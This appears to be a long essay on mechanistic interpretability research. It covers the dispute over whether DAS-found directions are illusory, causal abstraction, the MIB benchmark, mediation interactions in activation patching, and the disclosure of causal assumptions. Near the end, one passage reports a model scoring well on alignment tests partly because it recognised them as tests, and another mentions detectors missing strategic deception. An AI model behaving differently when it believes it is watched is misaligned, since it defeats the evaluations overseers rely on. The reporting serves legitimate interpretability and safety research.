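| Whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction that DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, yet replacing one direction inside it removed nearly half of that preference. Removing the part of the direction that has no influence on the next step eliminated most of this effect. If the layer stored the information along this direction, removing that part should have made little difference.

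The residual stream direction held up much better, and after further experiments they accepted it as faithful. They wanted researchers to support a successful patch with other evidence about how the network works, but they weren't rejecting DAS.

They also connected the problem to the ROME paper's method for editing facts. A patch along a single direction has nearly the same effect as a small edit to the network's weights, so an edit could succeed by activating a dormant pathway, even in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain why other researchers had found that edits worked about as well in layers where causal tracing hadn't located the fact.

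#### The reply from Stanford

Wu, Geiger and colleagues responded in January 2024 with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They rejected the word "illusion", arguing that what Makelov et al. described were simply facts about how networks represent information. They also made three narrower objections.

The first was that the test could reject a good direction. In the copying network, everyone agreed that the third unit, (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. Wu and colleagues split this direction into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched along the remainder from 5 into 1, the output rose only to 1.8, 20% of the full change. By this measure, the good direction also looked like an illusion.

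However, that result depends on the length of the remainder, which is about 0.45, while the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 makes the illusion vanish, as the patched activation is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues noted that the original code rescaled such vectors, but they thought this would make the apparent illusion larger.

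But the rescaled test doesn't show that Makelov and colleagues were right either, because in this network the direction they called illusory also passes. The network has a single output, so only one direction affects that output, and removing the disconnected part of either vector leaves that same direction. The test can distinguish between directions only in a layer with many outputs, such as the one in GPT-2.

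The second objection was that in GPT-2 the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers, although the model originally got 91.6% of them right. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything, and pointed out that DAS had reached about 85% in their own study of another model. They also distrusted the measure based on logits. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by about 50% but the answer hasn't changed.

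This example weakens the experiment less than it seems to. GPT-2 initially tended to assign the right name a much higher probability, with average odds of about 33 to 1. Halving the logit difference reduces those odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had also explained that they didn't rely on flipped answers because several components often contribute to the same signal, and three patches of this strength could together change the answer.

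The third objection was stronger. In the experiments on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may just make the network return the other prompt's answer, without revealing anything about how the network stores facts. Wu and colleagues said they would train on many examples and test on new ones.

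#### What the two sides still disagreed about

Nobody disputed the measurements, and nobody recommended trusting the MLP direction. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP layer, close to the original figures.

The disagreement was about what an interpretability method should find. Makelov and colleagues thought an explanation should describe the routes a network uses on ordinary inputs. They argued that if every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a direction like this, it is implausible that the network uses them all. Wu and colleagues agreed that such directions would be common, but they considered a dormant route part of the network's causal structure and so worth discovering.

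Both sides recognised that the copying network couldn't settle their disagreement, because its hidden layer can also be described in rotated coordinates where the "illusory" direction carries the signal and the good one combines disconnected and dormant parts. Makelov and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote, but argued that in a real transformer the same rotation would mix activations from different components.

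The exchange was an example of the engagement that had been missing in 2022. Nanda and his two co-authors tested an academic method closely and found a possible flaw. Wu and colleagues cited both the paper and the forum post by Nanda's group, listed causal scrubbing among related methods, and thanked all three for comments on a draft.

Geiger then became an author of the other side's paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), in the version that appeared at ICLR in 2024. The abstract still uses the label "interpretability illusions", which Geiger had rejected in January, for what naive subspace interventions can produce. He may have changed his mind about the word, or decided that it mattered less than the result.

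### How causal abstraction took in the safety community's methods

Geiger's main theory paper changed in the same period. He posted the first version with Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard in January 2023, under the title *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*. In the abstract they described several existing methods as special cases of causal abstraction, including mediation analysis and circuit-based explanations. In this paper the Stanford group allowed several swaps at once.

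By 2024 the paper had eleven authors and a new subtitle, *A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The version published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025 covers activation patching, path patching, causal tracing, sparse autoencoders and other methods. It also discusses Redwood's causal scrubbing in detail, although Redwood's post had not discussed Geiger's method in such detail.

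The safety community became interested in sparse autoencoders more recently. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each item corresponds to one understandable concept. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit results from Anthropic in 2023 with starting a rush of work on sparse autoencoders, but add that NLP researchers had studied sparse encodings for years.

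In the theory, a sparse autoencoder and DAS both provide new coordinates for an activation, and a researcher can then perform an interchange intervention on one coordinate instead of on a neuron. DAS needs a hypothesis about what the network computes to find its coordinates, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without one.

The groups now cited each other, but on somewhat unequal terms. The safety community's methods appear in the paper as instances of Geiger's framework, but fitting a method into a framework doesn't show that the method works. Not everyone had adopted the stricter ideas that came with the framework, either. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe noted that Geiger's and Mueller's groups wanted to reserve "mechanistic" for explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output, and that few others had followed.

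### A survey, a benchmark and a list of open problems

Three larger projects brought in more people. One was the survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, first released in August 2024. It sorts interpretability research by the kind of mediator studied, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction, and by how researchers search for it. Forum-based researchers working on sparse autoencoders could therefore find that work described in the terms of the 2020 mediation paper. Belinkov co-authored both the survey and the 2020 paper.

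Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe, Bau, Belinkov and others then built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) and presented it at ICML in 2025. MIB has two tracks, which roughly match the two traditions. In the first, researchers submit methods that, like Conmy's ACDC algorithm, find the components and connections that carry out a task. In the second, they submit methods for finding where a network stores a variable from a simple causal model, and the organisers score the methods with interchange interventions.

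This was the kind of benchmark that Geiger had asked for in December 2023. On the second track, DAS did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. The comparison favours DAS to some extent, since DAS is trained on examples of the target variable and sparse autoencoders aren't. But a shared test made it harder for each community to keep judging its favourite method by its own standards.

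In 2025, the NLP community's workshop BlackboxNLP used the MIB benchmark for a shared task. Three teams entered the circuit track and one entered the causal-variable track. They improved on earlier scores, but four entries are too few to suggest that many people from either group had adopted the other's methods.

The January 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues was the widest collaboration by author list. It included Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and Garriga-Alonso from the causal scrubbing team; Bau and Geva from academic interpretability; and Geiger, Casper, Conmy, Nanda, Stefan Heimersheim, Biderman, Wattenberg and Tegmark. Many of them had previously cited one another's work, or had failed to cite it where they should have. With so many authors, though, a shared byline doesn't show that any two of them worked closely together.

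The table groups some of the authors by background, but the categories are rough because several people belong in more than one. Geiger, for example, trained among linguists, works on the theory of causality and has organised a mechanistic interpretability workshop.

| Project | From NLP or academic interpretability | From the safety community | Specialists in causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makelov and colleagues, 2024 version | Geiger | Makelov, Lange, Nanda | None apart from Geiger |
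| Geiger's theory paper, 2025 version | Geiger, Potts, Wu | None apparent | Icard, Ibeling |
| Mueller's survey | Mueller, Belinkov, Bau | Samuel Marks | None apparent |
| MIB | Mueller, Wiegreffe, Belinkov, Bau | Iván Arcuschin, Rohan Gupta | None apart from Geiger |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Bau, Geva | Sharkey, Nanda, Conmy, Goldowsky-Dill | None apart from Geiger |
| Prize-winning paper on testing circuits | None apparent | Garriga-Alonso | Blei, Makar |

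Most of the new partners were interpretability researchers who used causal tools, rather than researchers who study causal inference itself. Icard and Duligur Ibeling are the clearest exceptions, having written about the foundations of causal inference with specialists in Pearl's tradition. But Icard was already working with Geiger in 2021, before the safety community published any of its patching methods. Of these projects, the paper on testing circuits seems to be the only one in which someone from the causal scrubbing team worked directly with causal inference researchers. The epidemiologists and statisticians who developed mediation analysis don't appear on any of the programmes or author lists.

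An NLP researcher can tell a forum-based researcher that Vig or Geiger has already used a method, while specialists in mediation analysis are more likely to ask what happens when several mediators affect one another, or whether a particular average is the right measure for the study's question.

### Did the meetings lead to the joint work?

Many of the important connections are older than the meetings that might have created them:

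- *2022:* Bau and Belinkov wrote the ROME paper together.
- *June 2023:* Geiger and Chan both gave feedback on the forum's comparison of their methods, a year before they organised a workshop.
- *October 2023:* Nanda and Geiger were co-authors on the paper about sentiment, two months before BlackboxNLP.
- *March 2024:* Marks, Mueller, Belinkov, Bau, Can Rager and Eric Michaud posted a paper that combined sparse autoencoders with circuits. Bau and Michaud were among the organisers of NEMI later that year.

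Of the meetings described here, only the one at MIT was early enough to have introduced Nanda to Geiger, and no public record shows that both attended. They could just as easily have met through the forum. Nanda's group was studying DAS by the summer of 2023, and asking a method's inventor about its problems is an ordinary way to begin a collaboration.

The ICML workshop also seems to have resulted from these ties more than it created them. Its organisers had to know each other well enough to propose it, and Nanda described it as a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing academic legitimacy.

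Several people who spoke or presented posters at NEMI, including Hadas Orgad, Tal Haklay, Nikhil Prakash and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, later worked on MIB with Bau and Belinkov. This is weak evidence that the workshop led to the benchmark, because Orgad and Haklay were at the Technion, where Belinkov works, Prakash was at Northeastern with Bau, and the two labs had been collaborating for some time.

The review of open problems is the joint project most likely to have grown out of a meeting. It appeared six months after the ICML workshop, and its authors include four of the workshop's seven organisers and three of its four panellists. But a review meant to represent the whole field would probably have included the same people even without the workshop.

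The meetings may have been more helpful to people with fewer connections. Nanda and Geiger didn't need a workshop to find each other, but a student presenting a poster in Vienna could hear from both communities in one day, and would have seen Vig, Geiger and causal scrubbing mentioned together in the call for papers. Nobody seems to have checked whether those students later cited more widely than students who didn't attend.

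New researchers have at least continued to get this opportunity. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) invited work on all aspects of mechanistic interpretability, including theoretical foundations, for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

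## Did citing causal work change how experiments are done?

Researchers can cite Pearl without adopting the practices of causal inference specialists, who state exactly what they want to estimate and what must be true for the estimate to be right. Interpretability researchers have adopted some techniques from the causal literature, especially replacing an activation with its value on a real second input, but they rarely state their assumptions as those specialists do. Some leading forum-based researchers now doubt that stricter causal tests are worth the effort.

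### How often do papers state their assumptions?

Identification assumptions are the conditions under which a measured quantity equals the causal quantity a study claims to estimate. Suppose an economist compares the wages of people who took a training course with those of people who didn't. The difference equals the effect of the course only if both groups would have earned the same without it. Economists normally state this assumption, so critics can attack it, for example by arguing that ambitious people are more likely to enrol.

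Lin and Liu (2026) looked for similar statements in interpretability papers for *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They picked ten papers on circuits and activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction, and probing. One coder assessed each paper on four questions:

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and name the basis for it? | 0 did both, 2 made an explicit claim without a basis, 8 only implied a causal claim |
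| Does the main text state identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
| Do the authors test an assumption? | 0 in full, 3 in part, 7 not at all |
| Do they treat a good score as proof of the causal claim? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no |

The last question is about a habit that Lin and Liu call "validation metric substitution". For example, a team may find that patching a component changes the model's answer and conclude that the model normally uses that component for the task. But the patch may have worked through a route that is normally dormant, as Makelov and colleagues warned. Their paper was one of the two that avoided this habit, and both were about the failures of existing tests.

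Conmy and colleagues cite Pearl, Vig and Geiger, but the coder found no statement of assumptions in their paper. The coder found a partial discussion of assumptions in the paper by Wang and colleagues, which doesn't cite Pearl. Geiger co-wrote four of the ten papers, and none of the four has a section dedicated to assumptions, so even authors who know the causal literature well don't seem to follow this convention.

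For a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers, seeing only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeded chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What they coded | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Statement of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
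| Test of an assumption | 77% | 0.52 |
| Good score treated as proof | 77% | 0.43 |

Neither coder found a section dedicated to identification assumptions in any of the 30 papers. The coders sometimes disagreed about whether a paper treated a good score as proof. Lin and Liu counted 19 papers that did when they resolved these disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 when they resolved them against the papers.

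The result of 0 out of 30 is weaker evidence than 0 out of 10, despite the larger sample, because someone who reads only an abstract can't tell whether the paper has a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they didn't recode the full texts, that the exact counts depend on the coding rules, and that they didn't choose the original ten papers at random. They also make mistakes about individual papers. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads, although the circuit has 26, and they fault the same paper for ignoring a problem that Makelov's team didn't raise until a year later.

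When Lin and Liu settled disagreements in the papers' favour, they found that all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction treated a good score as proof, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. They attribute the difference to published warnings about misleading patches. If they are right, arguing about a specific failure had more effect on how people wrote than citing causal theory did, though seven abstracts can't establish this.

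Economists also need these assumptions more than interpretability researchers, who can measure a head's indirect effect directly. The assumptions Lin and Liu list for patching concern the next step, inferring a mechanism from the measured effect. The circuit must include every relevant route, the patch must not activate a dormant one, and the output measure must capture the behaviour being studied. Researchers can check much of this with further experiments, and if they do, leaving out a formal section matters less.

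Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and to name the strategy behind it. In the main text, authors would number their assumptions, give a test or other check for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and ask conferences to teach reviewers to recognise boilerplate when they see it.

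### Which quantity is a claim about?

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should name the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. Otherwise, two teams can use the same word for different findings, and readers can't tell when a result should hold on new data.

Their main example is refusal. Suppose a researcher studies an activation h and announces that it "controls refusal". This could mean at least three things:

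- *Association:* h helps predict whether the model refuses, so p(refuse | h) differs from p(refuse).
- *Intervention:* setting h to some value h* changes how often the model refuses, so p(refuse | do(h = h*)) differs from p(refuse). The "do" means that someone sets the value rather than observing it.
- *Counterfactual:* on a particular prompt where the model gave a harmful answer, it would have refused if h had been h*.

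A probe that accurately predicts refusals from an activation h shows only that h is associated with refusal. An earlier layer might detect that a request is harmful and affect both h and the refusal, so changing h might have no effect on whether the model refuses. If setting h to h* raises the refusal rate on a set of test prompts from 20% to 70%, the researcher can claim an average effect of 50 percentage points for that change on those prompts. But this doesn't show that h is the model's only route to refusal, or that the change would work against a new kind of jailbreak.

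Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers. They compared each claim's wording with the kind of evidence behind it, using the same three levels. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had wording that could suggest more than the evidence supported. The figure fell to 47.0% when they excused claims whose only problem was a phrase such as "the circuit" or a conventional verb. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

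Language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 made the first set of annotations, and seven models then classified every claim using the same instructions. They agreed moderately on the gap between claim and evidence, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The instructions were also to treat a hedged claim such as "may encode" like an unhedged one. Joshi and colleagues say the audit measures how readers could misunderstand the wording, and they warn against using it to call the findings themselves unreliable.

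Some of the gaps also depend on a debatable classification. Joshi and colleagues count ordinary patching as evidence about interventions, and reserve the counterfactual level for methods such as causal scrubbing. But a researcher can rerun a deterministic network on the same prompt with one activation changed, and see what would have happened. It is harder to show that a mechanism is unique, or that an activation stands for a human concept such as honesty. Joshi and colleagues themselves list it as an open question when patching amounts to a counterfactual.

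### Patching one component also measures its interactions

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the result of patching a single component can depend heavily on what the rest of the network is doing. Even a precise causal term for that result can hide this dependence.

#### Two components joined by AND

Suppose a model gives the right answer only if components A and B are both on, and neither component affects the other. Both are on for the clean prompt, which gives an output of 1, and off for the corrupted prompt, which gives 0.

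Suppose an effect requires two components, A and B. *Denoising* patches a clean activation into the corrupted run, where both components are off. Switching on either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who only denoises will conclude that A doesn't matter. *Noising* patches a corrupted activation into the clean run, where both are on. Since switching off either one removes the whole effect, a researcher who only noises will conclude that A accounts for all of it.

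Heimersheim and Nanda had used this example in their 2024 guide, along with its opposite, a model that needs only one of the two components. Vaidvanathan and colleagues gave a general formula for the difference between the two experiments:

denoising effect = Y(corrupted run with A clean) − Y(corrupted run)

noising effect = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with A corrupted)

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

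| Measurement | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising A | 0 | 1 |
| Noising A | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction between A and the rest of the model | 1 | −1 |
| Sum of noising A alone and B alone | 2 | 0 |
| Noising both at once | 1 | 1 |

The interaction is positive if giving the rest of the model the clean input strengthens A's effect, and negative if it weakens that effect, as happens when a backup component does the same job as A. The total effect is the sum of the denoising effect, the direct effect that bypasses A, and the interaction. In the AND model this is 0 + 0 + 1, so the interaction accounts for all of it.

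Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, following the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Under Pearl's definition, both are natural indirect effects, apart from a change of sign, because a researcher can start from either prompt. Whether the natural indirect effect contains an interaction therefore depends partly on whose definition one uses, but the two experiments can give different results under either definition.

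#### When the interaction is large

Suppose a network's output is the square of the total in its residual stream. Component M contributes 1 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one, while everything that bypasses M contributes 2 and 5. Denoising M changes the output from (1 + 2)² = 9 to (3 + 2)² = 25, an effect of 16. Noising M changes it from (3 + 5)² = 64 to (1 + 5)² = 36, an effect of 28. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 12.

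Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction always has this form:

interaction = (change in M) × (average curvature) × (change in the bypass)

In the example this is 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, because the curvature of the square function is 2. In a real transformer, the changes are long lists of numbers and the curvature is a matrix, but the same reasoning applies. The interaction disappears if later layers respond linearly, and it tends to be small if the two prompts are very similar.

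Their experiments fit this account. They ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by noising effect and by denoising effect, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task in GPT-2 small | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, with one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
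| Indirect object identification, with the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, from Vig's work | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | 0.513 |
| Indirect object identification, with all names replaced | 0.509 |

In larger GPT-2 models, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 for replaced names and 0.10 for years. Whether a head seems important can therefore depend on the corrupted prompt and the direction of the patch.

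Some heads ranked very differently by denoising than by noising. In the indirect object circuit, one of the heads that copy the right name to the output had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, at 2.575 logits, but its noising effect, 0.294, was only the twelfth largest. Another of these heads ranked second by denoising and 142nd by noising. Its noising effect was below zero, so anyone who ranked heads by noising alone would think that it hurt the model's performance.

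Denoising missed other parts of the circuit. Nine heads that detect repeated names or pass along related information all ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one did by denoising. These heads contribute little unless later heads can use what they supply. Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore suggest using this interaction as a clue to what a head does, rather than replacing one ranking with the other.

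#### Groups of components

Interactions also make it hard to predict the effect of patching several components together. In the AND model, noising A and B separately gives effects that add up to 2, but noising both at once gives an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. With more components, every pair, trio and larger group can have its own interaction term, and the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have more than 67 million possible groups.

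Vaidvanathan and colleagues found an example in that circuit. When they replaced the activations of its 26 heads with those recorded on other names, the model's preference for the right name fell by about 4.8 logits, but when they replaced the activations of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit pushed the model towards the right name when the circuit was intact and towards the wrong name when it wasn't.

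Most of this detailed evidence comes from one task in a small, old model. Researchers chose that task because they already knew its circuit well, and Wang and colleagues had found the backup heads by disabling groups of heads together. The interaction scores don't replace such searches. For example, a negative score can suggest that a head has a backup, but not which head is the backup.

#### What mediation researchers already knew

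All of this would have been familiar to a specialist in mediation analysis. As Vaidvanathan and colleagues acknowledge, Robins and Greenland had described the pure indirect effect by 1992. In 2005, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showed how standard experiments can fail to isolate a path when one variable feeds both that path and a route around it. In 2013, VanderWeele split the total effect into direct, indirect and interactive parts.

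*Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators* (2020) extended an earlier approach to cover two mediators, with separate terms for two-way and three-way interactions. Interactions mattered to epidemiologists for practical reasons. In one study of a stomach infection, for example, drinking alcohol seemed to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older ones, a difference that an average effect would have concealed.

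Even the 2020 paper that forum researchers later cited had touched on the problem. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, Vig's team assumed there was no interaction and found that the two effects were about equal on one set of gender-bias prompts. The assumption was reasonable for prompts that differed by a single pronoun, but researchers who applied the technique to less similar prompts had reason to check it again.

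Interpretability researchers learned about interactions largely from their own experiments. Citing Vig was evidently not enough to bring over what mediation researchers had learned about them. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in 2022, and Heimersheim and Nanda explained the pattern in terms of AND and OR in 2024. In 2026, a team that included the causal inference researchers David Jensen and David Arbour made the formal connection to VanderWeele's work.

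### Which experimental practices did change?

The clearest change is in what researchers replace an activation with. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the replacement as usually coming from a run on a modified input, though some researchers have used zeros or averages. Vig and Geiger were already using modified inputs this way in 2020.

Heimersheim and Nanda explained that the main advantage of activation patching is that researchers can choose which difference to test. If someone studying how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" sets an activation to zero, this might disrupt anything from the model's knowledge of English to its knowledge of landmarks. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation changes only the language.

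Citing causal work may have helped spread the use of resampled activations, but it wasn't the only influence. Redwood Research argued for them in its causal scrubbing post, which cited neither Vig nor Geiger. Researchers also still use average activations for some purposes. An average activation may not match what any input produces, so the decomposition into indirect effects and interactions doesn't apply to it.

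Researchers also distinguish more carefully between the two directions of patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) follows Heimersheim and Nanda in presenting noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. Joshi and colleagues recommend doing both. Yet according to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, noising alone remains the default for measuring a component's importance. In the OR model, noising alone would miss both components.

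Shared benchmarks are another improvement. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues complained that most interpretability studies used ad hoc evaluations. A year later, Mueller, Geiger and others introduced MIB, a common benchmark. But a benchmark can also hide the problem of interactions. Some researchers test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method could do well on them and still fail on an ordinary language model.

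### Should researchers care about faithful explanations?

Better causal tests help only if researchers want to know whether their explanations are faithful, or describe what the network really does. Buck Shlegeris came to doubt that this was a useful goal. In his review of causal scrubbing, he still considered its score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. But he thought the method's main contribution was showing how poor existing explanations were, and he was glad that this had led Redwood to leave the field.

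Shlegeris said few others had adopted causal scrubbing because it was annoying to implement, it made people's explanations look bad, and the field wasn't very focused on checking whether explanations were faithful. Someone replying to the review pointed out that researchers had used it with some success on very small models, including one that did modular arithmetic. Shlegeris thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a realistic model or was likely to. He therefore wanted to judge methods by practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to supervise it.

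Greenblatt, Nanda, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) had debated the same issue in the forum dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* One participant argued that existing work explained too little of models' performance to be close to its ambitious goals, but still thought the field was a reasonable bet for some resources.

By December 2025, Nanda had also moved towards practical tests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that his team at Google DeepMind had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead use "proxy tasks", measurable problems on current models that resemble those the team expects with future ones.

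One of his examples came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly on some existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They only partly understood the model, but they learned that the original result was misleading.

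The Google DeepMind team also had a more specific complaint about faithfulness scores. It had spent much of its time in 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reproduced a model's activations, but nobody knew how small the remaining error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The researchers learned more when they tested their prediction that probes built on sparse autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found that the probes mostly didn't.

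Joshi and colleagues draw a different lesson from similar failures. They argue that researchers can generalize from a method's success on a proxy task only if they can rule out explanations that work on the proxy but fail elsewhere. In their view, the probes' training data hadn't settled which features should carry over, and researchers could have predicted the failure from causal theory. Still, testing on new data is what exposed the problem. Google DeepMind's researchers also concede that proxies can mislead. For example, a lie detector might do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception because it catches only models that openly write about lying.

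Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the more ambitious goal in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*. He wants researchers to test circuits with causal scrubbing or a successor. Like Shlegeris, he thinks strict tests make explanations look bad, and he reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available measures. He concludes that the field should reward rigorous work even when its results look less impressive. His own team used an easier test, replacing everything outside a circuit with average activations.

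A commenter replied that people could never fully understand such detailed systems, and that self-repair made even approximate explanations difficult. In self-repair, other components compensate when a researcher disables one, as in the OR model. Google DeepMind's researchers had also cited self-repair as a reason causal interventions don't give clean information. Vaidvanathan and colleagues consider this kind of interaction worth measuring.

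The disagreement doesn't follow the old division between forums and universities. Christopher Potts, who helped develop causal abstraction, admitted in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that he had no success story to show that interpretability had made AI safer. He still wants deeper theory and more concrete improvements to models. But if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial tests of its behaviour in the near term, and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

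## Did citation habits change in other research areas?

Most of the researchers who cited causal work more fully in 2023 had taken part in the arguments over it or knew people who had. If the wider community also learned from those arguments, researchers on other topics should have become more careful too. The test is whether, after mid-2023, they named their closest predecessors in the first public version of their work and explained how their own work differed, without a critic having to ask.

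The first version of a paper matters because citations in later versions may have been added only in response to complaints. Good citations in a recent paper are also weak evidence of change without a baseline, since some authors cited earlier work carefully long before 2023. Most of the cases below are known because someone complained, so they can't show how common the problem was.

### Superposition and entanglement

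In 2020, Chris Olah and his colleagues described polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation for them. A network may represent more features than it has neurons, with each feature stored as a direction across several neurons.

Stephen Casper objected in February 2023 that machine learning researchers had been studying much the same problem since 2012 under the name "entanglement". The vocabulary was also older than the safety community's work. In 2016, Arora and colleagues called words with several meanings polysemous and described their representations as in superposition.

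The two ideas overlap but are different. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, along the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, so the features are entangled. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis without losing information.

Now suppose the same two neurons represent three features, along directions 120 degrees apart. No rotation can give each feature its own axis, because there are only two axes. The dot product of any two of the directions is −1/2, so if only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero recovers the right answer. But if the first two features are both active with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its strength. Superposition therefore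 works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Researchers on superposition study when a network will represent more features than it has neurons, despite these errors.

Casper thought the early articles on polysemantic neurons barely engaged with the older literature, although their authors seemed to know it. The 2020 article mentioned entanglement without a citation. He found the discussion of related work much more thorough in the 2022 study of superposition in small networks by Anthropic researchers.

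In another paper that year, several of the same people proposed an activation function that makes neurons in a layer compete. Casper complained that they had said very little about earlier uses of such competition, which go back at least to AlexNet, an image model from 2012. So overlapping teams wrote one good related-work section and one poor one before anybody had complained about causal scrubbing. A good section from 2024 could also be due to ordinary variation.

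### Contrast-consistent search and probing

Contrast-consistent search also belongs to the baseline, since Burns and colleagues published it in December 2022, the same month as causal scrubbing. They wanted to find out from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. Researchers ordinarily train a probe for this on statements labelled true or false, but Burns and colleagues wrote each question in two versions, one answered "yes" and one answered "no", and trained a classifier without labels showing which answer was right.

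Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities of truth that the classifier gives to the two versions. Training minimises:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory statements. The second term discourages the classifier from answering 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the first term is 0 but the second is 0.25. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" leaves the total unchanged for a perfectly confident and consistent classifier, so researchers still have to work out which label is which.

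Casper considered the method promising but thought it needed a plainer name, such as "contrastive probing". He also preferred "self-supervised" to "unsupervised", because the method needs pairs of opposing statements. The paper called its classifier a probe, but its related-work section didn't engage with the research on probing. Hoyt and colleagues had trained probes without ordinary supervision in 2021. The method differed from ordinary probing because it trained on the pairs without truth labels, but it was still a kind of probing.

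Later critics approached such classifiers much as NLP researchers had approached probes. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes a 2024 warning by Levinstein and Herrmann that probes might detect whether a sentence contains a negation rather than whether it is true. This is a form of the older worry that a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Authors who had started from the probing literature would have known about that worry, and some tests for it, from the beginning.

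### Steering vectors

Alex Turner and his colleagues posted a method for steering GPT-2 XL on the Alignment Forum in May 2023, just before the period that the test covers. They ran the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference while the model processed a new prompt:

h_steered = h + c(h_A − h_B)

In this formula, h is an activation on the new prompt, h_A and h_B are the activations on the two short prompts, and c sets the strength. Adding a vector for "weddings" made the model more likely to talk about weddings. The team measured side effects with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. The vector multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on sentences about weddings and by 0.994 on unrelated sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of the text instead multiplied perplexity by 0.890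 and 1.132, respectively, so it made unrelated sentences harder to predict.

Subramani and colleagues had already added "steering vectors" to the activations of GPT-2 small in 2022. They optimised each vector until the model produced a chosen sentence, and could change a sentence's sentiment by adding and subtracting vectors. Turner's team named this as the most closely related work and explained that their own vectors came from a subtraction and needed no optimisation. They thought their method revealed more about the model, because subtraction could work only if the model already stored such concepts roughly as directions.

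#### The argument in the comments

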